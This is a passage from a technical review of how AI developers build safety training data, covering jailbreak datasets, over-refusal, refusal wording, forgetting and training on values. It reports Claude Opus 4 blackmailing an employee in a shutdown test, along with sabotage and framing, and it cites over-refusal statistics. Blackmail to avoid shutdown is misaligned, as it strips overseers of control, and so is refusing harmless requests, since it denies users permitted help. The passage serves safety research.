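Reviewing the other 9,500 responses would cost $71,250, or $375 for each remaining fault. A judge model can make the search cheaper. If it marked 1,000 responses as doubtful and they contained 150 of the faults, people could find those faults for $50 each. These numbers are invented. Even with a judge model, the developer would need to review a random sample of the unmarked responses to learn what the judge misses.

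People can also write the responses that models handle badly, such as those for users who are afraid of their partners. AITraining.jobs gives a median advertised rate of $180 an hour for medicine and nursing roles at Handshake AI. If experts at that rate wrote 300 of the 10,000 responses and spent an hour on each, their work would cost $54,000. The total, including review of 5% of the model's work, would be about $79,000, a fifth of the cost of having people write everything. The rate at Invisible, another platform, is $37 an hour, so the cost depends heavily on whom the developer hires.

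This arrangement uses expert time where it is most valuable, as with the clinicians who wrote ideal responses for OpenAI, but it depends on recognising the hard cases. A user who is afraid may not say so plainly, and a classifier could send that conversation to the writer model with the ordinary ones. Little is known about how much of this work the leading companies still give to people. Lambert notes that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public.

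### Egida, a small documented pipeline

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that a small team could copy. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets, checked them by hand and sorted them into 27 topics. They then added jailbreaks to expand these into a dataset of 61,830 requests called Egida.

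They produced the safe responses as follows:

1. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, answered the plain requests under a system prompt that told them to respond in "the safest and most harmless way possible".
2. The classifier Llama Guard 3 marked each answer as safe or unsafe.
3. If both answers were safe, the researchers took Mistral's.
4. The researchers reviewed the selected responses.
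5. They paired each response with its plain request and with all the disguised versions.

The last step saved a lot of work, since fewer than 3,000 responses covered more than 60,000 requests.

Mistral was preferred for its safe answers, which were fuller and better written than Phi's, even though 21% of its answers to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 1% of Phi's. Phi's safe answers were mostly short ones such as "I cannot help with that". The classifier could discard unsafe answers, but it could not make a short refusal more helpful. When a filter checks the writer model's answers, a developer can choose the writer for the quality of its best answers and use a safer model where the writer fails.

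The approach depends on the filter, Llama Guard, which was far from perfect. Five of the researchers labelled 1,000 model responses, with three people judging each one. Excluding responses they marked as uncertain, they agreed with Llama Guard 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (75%). Llama Guard could still pass many answers that a reviewer would reject, which is a good reason for the human check at the end.

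The team used the responses for DPO, with the safe response as the preferred answer and the target model's own unsafe answer as the rejected one. Training reduced the jailbreak success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics and attack styles that were not in the training data. For most of the models, the first 2,000 examples produced most of the improvement.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost of training at about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones, counting only rented computing time. At the review cost assumed earlier, checking 2,949 responses would cost about $22,000, roughly a thousand times as much as training a large model on them.

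Mistral's fuller answers did not prevent over-refusal in every model. Llama 3.1 70B became the safest of the four models tested, but after training on nearly 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", so the count may include helpful answers that contained an apology.

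## How the wording of responses affects over-refusal and how long safety lasts

Meta had run into over-refusal a few years before Egida with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could talk about anything. Meta opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe how they used its public conversations to retrain it in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*.

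### One safe message or several

The researchers ran a safety classifier over the chatbot's messages and replaced the unsafe ones. The simplest version used the same replacement every time: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" In a second version, software took a topic from the last message and put it into one of several templates, so the replacement named the subject being avoided. A third version added counterexamples, which paired a harmless conversation with a safe message, and training made that message less likely.

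| Added to the training data | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations | Replies that a reward model rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Unsafe messages, as examples of what not to say | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| One fixed safe message | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Varied safe messages | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Varied safe messages and counterexamples | 99.6% | 90.4% |

The fixed message made the chatbot safe but made its conversation much worse, because it kept changing the subject when nothing was wrong. Varying the message solved most of this problem, but the chatbot still overused the safe messages, and its word overlap with replies written by experts fell from 17.5 to 15.6. Adding the counterexamples brought the overlap back up to 17.2. Training only against the unsafe messages barely improved safety and often made the chatbot incoherent, probably because it had too few examples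 of what to say instead.

All these scores were computed automatically for a small, 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. The classifier that measured safety had also selected the messages to replace, so the figures near 100% are probably too high.

Trusting users' flags can also teach a chatbot to change the subject too often. In the same data, users had flagged 2,272 of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, but crowd workers who reviewed them rated 46% good. A developer who trusted the flags would have written roughly a thousand safe messages for conversations that didn't need them.

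### Harmless requests in the training data

The amount of safety data also affects over-refusal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safe responses, written by GPT-3.5, to 20,000 ordinary training examples. A few hundred made the models substantially safer with little effect on standard benchmark scores. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions such as "How can I kill weeds?"

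A reasoning model can learn to refuse harmless requests from very few examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model s1.1-7B on three existing safety datasets, and then on ten examples from each. Before this training, the model answered every harmless request in XSTest.

| Safety dataset | XSTest requests answered, full dataset (about 1,000 examples) | XSTest requests answered, ten examples |
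|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 49.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 81.2% | 43.8% |

Models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on fixed phrases from the data, such as "I should not answer this question". R1-ACT also has a fixed structure, but its reasoning labels each request as harmful or harmless. The ten examples drawn from it all happened to involve harmful requests, and over-refusal rose sharply. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate the template with refusing. As with BlenderBot, the model needed examples where the safe response was wrong.

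The evidence on wording alone is mixed. In Kim and Kim's experiment, removing the stock refusal from the start of each answer greatly reduced over-refusal. But in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference: Llama-3-8B refused 9.2% of safe XSTest requests after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on responses that discussed the particular request. Their training data had nine ordinary requests for every harmful one, which may have kept over-refusal low whatever the wording. For a developer with a limited budget, adding harmless requests that resemble the flagged ones is probably a better first step than rewriting every refusal. In the private-messages case, these would include a request from the user who wants to protect their own messages.

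### How a model learns a fixed refusal

Wording seems to have a clearer effect on how safe the model is after later training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an "outlier", a narrow pattern that the model learns easily but that has little connection to the other responses it can produce.

To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, or a response written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 training steps and repeated them almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it hadn't seen. So it can learn to refuse the same way it would learn to recite any sentence when a request looks harmful.

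The researchers also measured the gradient, which indicates how strongly and in which direction training pushes each weight. They used four harmful requests and looked only at the last layer of Llama-3-8B, which turns the model's internal activity into scores for possible next tokens.

| Training target | Initial loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
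| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Response to the particular request | 1.23 | 7.3 |

The gradient for the fixed refusal was eight times as large as the gradient for the response written for the request. The gradient for a fixed explanation was in between, so a longer template is not equivalent to a response that addresses what the user asked. But as with the losses, length could explain part of the gap, and four requests is a very small sample.

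### Why unfamiliar text changes a model more

The link between unfamiliar text and large gradients follows from the SFT loss. Write *p*(*v*) for the model's probability of token *v* and *z*(*v*) for the score behind it. If the target token is *y*, then

∂L/∂*z*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) − 1 if *v* = *y*, and *p*(*v*) otherwise

If the model already gives the target token a probability of 0.9, training pushes the token's score up with a strength of 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the strength is 0.99. An answer with many unlikely tokens therefore produces strong pushes at many positions. The model uses the same weights for mathematics, conversation and everything else, so these pushes can disturb abilities unrelated to the answer. However, common training software rescales gradients, so a gradient eight times as large in the table doesn't mean the weights change eight times as much.

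Perplexity is the usual measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. For an answer of *n* tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. In the invented example from earlier, the three-token refusal "I can't help" had a total loss of 4.38 before training, so its perplexity was exp(4.38/3), or about 4.3. Training lowered the perplexity to 1.2.

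### What survives further training

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST). They give each harmful request to a chat model from the same family as the model being trained, with an instruction to analyse why the request is harmful and respond accordingly. Despite this instruction, 94% of the Llama writer model's answers at first opened with a conventional refusal. After the researchers weakened the model's tendency to refuse, that share fell to 0.2%, and the average answer grew from 36 words to 117. Because a writer model with weakened safety training can produce unsafe answers, they checked samples from each category of harm.

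They then trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. To see how well safety lasted, they trained each model on another 10,000 ordinary examples with no safety data. The table gives the share of answers that a language model judged harmful on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. "Usual chat answers" are what the chat model wrote without the NEST instruction.

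| Model | Safe responses used | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual chat answers | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Usual chat answers | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% |
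| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Usual chat answers | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% |

NEST gave the safest model in every comparison, both before and after the further training. But even the best responses lost much of their effect, and all three NEST models ended up giving harmful answers to more than half of the requests. (The safety data also differed between models: Qwen's harmful requests came from the dataset Do Not Answer, Mistral's from SorryBench and Llama's from BeaverTails.)

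It is also unclear whether NEST's safety fades more slowly. For Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 points with fixed refusals, and NEST ended with a lower harmful share only because it started with one. For Llama, the share rose less with NEST than with fixed refusals (26 points against 38), and for Mistral the difference was small. The usual chat answers led to a smaller rise than NEST on two of the three models. However, a small rise can mislead, since a model that starts out unsafe has little safety to lose.

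Another test with Llama gives better evidence that the wording helps safety last. After training on 7,473 school math problems, the model with fixed refusals refused 16% of harmful requests, down from 61%. The NEST model refused 34%, down from 68%, so it kept half of its refusals while the other kept about a quarter.

Other graders also ranked the NEST version of Llama as the safest, with one exception. On a stricter count of answers with highly specific harmful detail, NEST had 5.2% and fixed refusals had 4.0%, a difference of about six answers. The difference is small, but a response that explains a danger still needs a careful check for what it reveals. The NEST model's refusals were also about four times as long, averaging 71 words, and nobody asked users whether they wanted the longer refusals.

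### How far perplexity predicts the loss

Zhang and colleagues used the original pretrained models to measure the perplexity of the safety-trained models' answers. Within each of the three settings, lower perplexity was associated with a smaller later rise in harmfulness (correlations between 0.49 and 0.67). In the pooled results, the correlation was only 0.28, so perplexity accounted for about 8% of the variation. Below a perplexity of about 3, more familiar wording brought no proportional improvement.

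A smaller experiment isolates the effect of familiarity better, because every response came from the model being trained. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each request from Alpaca-7B, kept the safe ones, and used different rules to choose the preferred answer for DPO. When they chose the answer with the lowest perplexity, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.8% after DPO to 58.6% after further training. When they chose the one with the highest perplexity, it rose from 12.9% to 65.8%. Choosing a safe answer at random gave 61.0% after further training, about the same as NEST's rule, which balances safety and helpfulness.

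A developer could therefore use perplexity to choose between two responses that reviewers have already approved. But perplexity is a poor test of quality, because an unsafe answer can have low perplexity under the model that wrote it.

Safety lasted longer when the 1,000 NEST responses were mixed with fewer ordinary examples, but the models got worse at ordinary requests. With 80% safety data, only 250 ordinary examples were left, which could explain much of that decline.

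### A model's own answers, another model's, and RL

If unfamiliar text is the problem, training a model on its own answers should solve it. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this in *Retaining by Doing* (2026) on three skills: following instructions, general knowledge, and an arithmetic game. They trained each model on its own correct answers, on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, or with RL. Then they measured how much its scores dropped on the other tasks, including competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the average drop in percentage points for the two smallest models, with negative numbers indicating gains.

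| Model and skill learned | SFT on its own answers | SFT on the larger model's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

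RL caused almost no forgetting. SFT on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than SFT on the larger model's answers in three of the six rows and more in the other three, so using the model's own answers did not reliably reduce forgetting.

The likely reason is that the model wrote all the answers before training began, and after one pass through the data it has changed enough that they no longer quite match what it would write. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT reached about the same skill with little or no forgetting. They also ruled out two other explanations for RL's advantage. It did not depend on the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and models trained with a simpler RL algorithm also forgot little.

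The researchers illustrate the mechanism with a toy model whose behaviour forms two clusters, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT trains on examples from the new target, and the quickest way to cover them is partly to take probability away from the old cluster. RL trains on examples the model generates, so it can move the new cluster towards the target and leave the old one alone. When they put the target very far away, RL also began to cause forgetting.

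How much the models forgot during SFT also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new skill, even with more passes through the data.

In these experiments, the models were learning other skills, and safety was one of the things they could forget. Still, the results suggest changing how Meta trained Llama 2 with safety prompts. The developer could sample new answers under the prompt before each training pass instead of only once at the start. This takes more computation than reusing stored answers, but unlike the fully on-policy version of context distillation, it gives reviewers answers to read.

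### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

A developer who already has good responses from elsewhere can ask the target model to put them into its own words. Xie and colleagues did this with their three safety datasets, having the model rephrase both the existing reasoning and the answer. They kept the original if the model rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it.

| Training data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, reworded | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, reworded |
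|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% for reasoning and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time. Rewording therefore recovered much of the lost reasoning performance on two of the datasets, but none of the models returned to the original reasoning score. In PolicyAlign's SFT comparison, training on another model's answers lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 13 points, which fits the same pattern.

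The small safety loss on DirectRefusal came mostly from disguised requests, where safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. A version with 32 billion parameters showed the same trade-off, as reasoning rose from 47.0% to 60.1% and safe answers to disguised requests fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

Familiar wording may be only part of the explanation. DirectRefusal's reasoning is very short and always the same, so training on the original data may have led the model to answer mathematics questions without reasoning first. Rewording would restore longer, more varied reasoning as well as a familiar style, which could explain why STAR-1, which already contained detailed reasoning, gained so little from it.

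Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied a stronger version of the method to mathematics. They let the model try each problem up to ten times and kept a correct solution if it found one. If it found none, they showed it an expert's solution and asked it to solve the problem again in its own way. They used the expert's text only when this failed too, which for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about one problem in ten. Training on the expert solutions alone lowered that model's average score on five mathematics tests from 15.4% to 11.4%. Training on the mixture raised it to 19.1%.

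The same order would work for flagged turns. The first choice would be the model's own answer under the policy, if a reviewer approves it. The second would be the model's restatement of an expert's response, and the last would be the expert's exact words. Checking these answers is harder than checking solutions in mathematics, where the final number is known.

### When another model's answers make a chatbot less safe

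Answers from a stronger model can cost a chatbot some of its safety as well as some of its mathematics. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety prompts each time but different sources for the preferred and rejected answers. They then measured how often 100 harmful requests succeeded. These are averages over the six models:

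| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| People's choice from an existing dataset | The model's own | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% |
| People's choice from an existing dataset | The answer people rejected | 26% |
| Best of 11 models' answers | Worst of the same answers | 22% |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14% |

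A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the last two rows. People chose the preferred answers in the existing dataset, but language models wrote them, so the table contains no test of human-written answers.

In the first three rows, the preferred and rejected answers always have different authors, so the model can tell them apart by style without learning anything about safety. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. The researchers tried matching the answers' length, cleaning up their formatting, and matching their relevance to the request, but none of these helped much. Either the style difference lies elsewhere, or something else is wrong with the pairs.

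One possible explanation is that nobody checked whether the preferred answer in those three rows was safer than the model's own. In the last three rows, people or a reward model had compared the answers, and far fewer harmful requests succeeded. The fairest test of authorship is therefore to compare the last two rows, which used the same kind of selection. Harmful requests succeeded 22% of the time with many authors and 14% with one. Using the model's own answers still looks better, but by a much smaller margin than in the top rows.

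This matters for flagged turns because the obvious DPO pair has the same structure, with a rejected answer written by the chatbot and a replacement written by somebody else. Such pairs can work, as they did for Egida, where a classifier had confirmed which answers were safe. Adding some pairs in which the chatbot wrote both answers would be safer still.

SFT on a safer model's answers can also make a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three smaller chat models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower share than any of the three smaller models. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from each smaller model.

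| Student model | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Chance could explain the increase for Llama, but not the other two increases. The researchers classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or role-play that stayed just within the rules. Removing those and keeping only simple refusals made two of the student models safer than they had been at the start.

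This does not necessarily contradict NEST, where responses that discussed the request beat stock refusals, because the two studies varied different things. NEST's responses still declined the request but changed the wording to explain why it was harmful, whereas many of o1-mini's boundary answers gave the user part of what they asked for. A small model may learn from these answers to engage with harmful requests without learning where o1-mini stopped. The students had also already been through safety training, and any new training can weaken its effects.

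The finding is a problem for safe completions, which are boundary answers by design. It doesn't mean that developers should go back to stock refusals, because the researchers tested harmful prompts and school mathematics, and a chatbot that refused every question about a partner's phone would look fine on both. Even the simple refusals lowered the students' mathematics scores by 4 to 9 points. For a small chatbot, though, it makes sense to train on safe completions only where the policy states clearly how far the help may go, and to test the result on harmful requests before adding more.

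### What this implies for human writing

None of these studies trained a chatbot on safety responses written by people and then measured how well its safety lasted. Any conclusions about human writers are therefore inferences from experiments with model-written text.

People's writing is probably less familiar to a chatbot than its own answers, so training on it should disturb the chatbot's other abilities more. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* reports a result consistent with this, in which human text eroded two models' existing safety more than synthetic text did. But a careful writer's response to the worried user resembles NEST's best targets in that it addresses the particular request and differs from the response to the next one. A tired writer who pastes in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" produces the kind of target that did worst in the NEST experiments. The writer's care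 may therefore matter more than whether the writer is human, but nobody has tested this directly.

Having the chatbot restate the human response is a sensible compromise, as long as somebody compares the two versions. Suppose a counsellor writes this for the user who is afraid of their partner:

> Please don't raise this with your partner until you've talked to an advocate about how to stay safe.

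The chatbot might restate it like this:

> It could help to talk to an advocate as well as having an open conversation with your partner.

The second version reads well and would probably have a lower perplexity, but it omits the warning that justified hiring the counsellor. For a sentence like that one, the developer should keep the counsellor's words, even if their perplexity is higher.

A direct test would be inexpensive. A developer could take 1,000 flagged turns with approved human responses, have the chatbot restate those responses, and train one copy of the chatbot on each version, mixing in the same ordinary data. Both copies would then go through the company's next round of ordinary training. Reviewers would compare their answers to harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and mathematics problems before and after that round. Until someone runs this test, the cheapest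 protection is to keep the replacement responses and include some of them in every later round of training, as Fang and colleagues did.

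## What the model learns beyond the response: reasons, values and hidden traits

Even safety that lasts is of limited use if it covers only the kinds of request in the training data. Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes did serious harm in tests where they worked as agents. In one fictional scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

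*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, attributes this mostly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

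### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on dilemmas much like the tests. They sampled Claude's responses and used a judge model to discard those in which it took the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered its rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. This rate is an average over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

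They then tried a form of context distillation, with temporary instructions in the system prompt, and filtered the responses as before. The best instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%. (Anthropic's shorter post attributes the 3% to "rewriting" the responses, but in the longer account Claude wrote new ones under the added prompt.)

The appendix prints the instructions. Six short versions each describe one disposition, such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions. The best version combines several of these dispositions. It describes a model "deeply opposed to deception or deviating from established guidelines and regulations" that argues openly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to people. None of the versions mentions blackmail, sabotage or being shut down.

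Another prompt, which begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals", works in the opposite way and makes misbehaviour more likely. The researchers put it before well-behaved responses during training so that the model learned to behave well despite it, and they report that this lowered misalignment by more.

Two printed samples show how the added instructions changed the responses. In both, the model could cheat in an unfair comparison with another system but declines. Without the instructions, it mostly weighs its assigned goals and dismisses sabotage in a couple of sentences, while with them it lists its obligations, acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. Claude's extended thinking was off, so these reasons appear in the visible response, unlike the reasoning in deliberative alignment.

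Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. The drop from 15% to 3% is large, and it persisted when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But the added prompt probably changed other things besides the reasons, such as the tone of the responses and what the model planned to do next. A cleaner test would keep the prompted responses and delete only the sentences that explain them.

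### The "difficult advice" dataset

Training a model on near-copies of a test can also improve its behavior on that test without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas closely resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

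Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice:

1. Split Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't give.
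5. Sample a response under a system prompt that includes a relevant part of the constitution.
6. Show the whole conversation to a new instance of Claude, along with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers removed steps 4 and 6 in turn to see how much each contributed.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
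|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, no added prompt (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, best added prompt (29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

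With the full pipeline, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Almost all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. Training on the drafts from step 5 barely improved on the original 22%, even though the model that wrote them had part of the constitution in its prompt.

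That is surprising, because responses written under an added prompt were enough to reach 3% on the dilemma dataset. One likely explanation is that the dilemmas were more similar to the test. Claude itself faced the temptation in them, so a decent response was close to what the test required. Advice to a user is much less similar, and perhaps only very good responses carry over to the test. But the dilemma dataset was also about ten times as large and used different prompts, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

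Steps 2 to 4 are unnecessary for flagged turns, since real users have already written the messages. The other steps combine two familiar methods, a draft under a safety prompt and a revision against the policy. Constitutional AI's original loop started from a harmful answer and a randomly chosen principle, whereas this rewrite starts from an acceptable draft and the section that applies. In the private-messages case, the draft might be:

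> I can't help you read their messages in secret. I can help you plan a conversation with them instead.

The rewrite might be:

> I won't help you read their messages in secret, because they haven't agreed to it, and finding out could make it even harder for them to talk to you. Weeks of distance would worry most people, though. What would you ask them if you knew they'd answer honestly?

Both versions follow the invented policy, and a hurried reviewer would approve either. Only the rewrite gives a reason, which is that the partner hasn't consented. The same reason would apply to an employer who wants to track an employee in secret. At the rates assumed earlier, a second pass over 10,000 responses would cost about $1,600, which is less than paying people to review 3% of them.

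However, Anthropic's tests used fictional dilemmas for agents, not flagged chat turns, and the experiments covered only Claude models. The experiments also included no comparison with human writers, who can give reasons too, so a counsellor's response might have taught the model just as much.

A test for blackmail also can't show whether a model has become too cautious. In the one full example Anthropic prints, a security architect for a power grid asks what limit to set on automated defences. Claude says it shouldn't be the one to recommend a number, then explains in several hundred words how to think about the decision. The advice is sensible, but a chatbot that avoided every request for a number would be frustrating to use.

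In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind later tried nearly the same pipeline on Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger Gemini model drafted responses with a desired trait in its system prompt, then refined them in a separate conversation. Training on the results improved behaviour on four kinds of test unlike the training data, including one in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to endorse delusions. The team thought critique and rewriting was the most important stage and recommends saving the most expensive model for it. This view comes from a second developer, but it is an impression from an informal project, not a measured result like Anthropic's 1% against 19%.

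### One response, several possible motives

Without a stated reason, a response can fit several motives, just as it can fit several rules. The careful answer to the worried user could come from respect for the partner's consent, a wish to keep couples together, or a habit of avoiding anything about partners and phones. These motives lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

| Motive the model might learn | An employer wants to track an employee in secret | A user wants to keep messages private from a partner | A user is afraid of a partner |
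|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for consent | Declines | Helps | Helps the user stay safe |
| Keeping couples together | May help | Urges openness | Suggests talking it over |
| Avoiding partners and phones | May help | Refuses | May refuse |

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which motive a model learns. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its written policy and the reasons for it. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text rather than chats.

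In a demonstration of the method, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were trained on different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other by a fondness for American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had less effect on models that weren't trained on the cheese chats.

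The method also worked on the email scenario and similar tests. The researchers wrote a policy that explains why an AI should not put its own survival first, then trained two models on documents about it and on simple one-turn conversations. The comparison in the middle column copies the supervised stage of deliberative alignment and does not use the documents.

| Model | Misaligned actions before training | After fine-tuning on reasoning and answers | After documents, then fine-tuning |
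|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on answers alone also beat fine-tuning with reasoning. But with enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3 reached almost zero with or without the documents, so they seem most useful to a developer with few examples, as is common with flagged turns.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the policy. They started with five bare rules, then added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed sub-rules. Both additions made the models behave better in the tests. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Sub-rules cut this to 12% and explanations to 2%. In the invented policy, the developer could explain the first line by adding that people have a right to decide who reads their messages.

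### How easily a few examples change the motive

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated parts of this work and found the effects fragile. They measured whether the documents and the cheese chats reinforced each other. If *T* is how often a model expresses the value, the quantity is

I = [*T*(documents and chats) − *T*(chats only)] − [*T*(documents only) − *T*(neither)]

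The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also trains on the chats, and the second is their effect on a model that doesn't. Suppose the documents raise pro-American answers from 32% to 50% with the chats, and from 30% to 35% without them. Then I = 18 − 5 = 13 points. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five could have been chance. On Llama, the American value had an I of 16 points, but there was no sign of an effect for affordability.

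Their main experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a fair-allocation charter. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones where the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter. With this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

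In conversation, however, the model still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before. A developer who asks a retrained chatbot about its policy could therefore get excellent answers even if the chatbot doesn't follow that policy in practice.

The email test results replicated better. Baines and colleagues re-measured Li and colleagues' published models and got similar results. When they then replaced 2% of the good fine-tuning examples with bad ones, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, but to 65% without them. At 20% bad examples, even the model with the documents returned to its original rate.

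This suggests that adding a small number of examples where the motives lead to different answers could teach the model the right motive for a replacement response. A few dozen responses about employers, frightened partners and people protecting their own phones might teach it better than thousands more refusals to help someone spy on a partner. The same sensitivity makes careless responses risky. Two hundred faulty responses among 10,000 are also 2%, and they could do a lot of damage if they all support the same wrong motive. The comparison with the crews probably exaggerates this danger, because those 164 assignments were the only ones that showed which motive was right. In a good set of replacement responses, many others would contradict the faulty ones.

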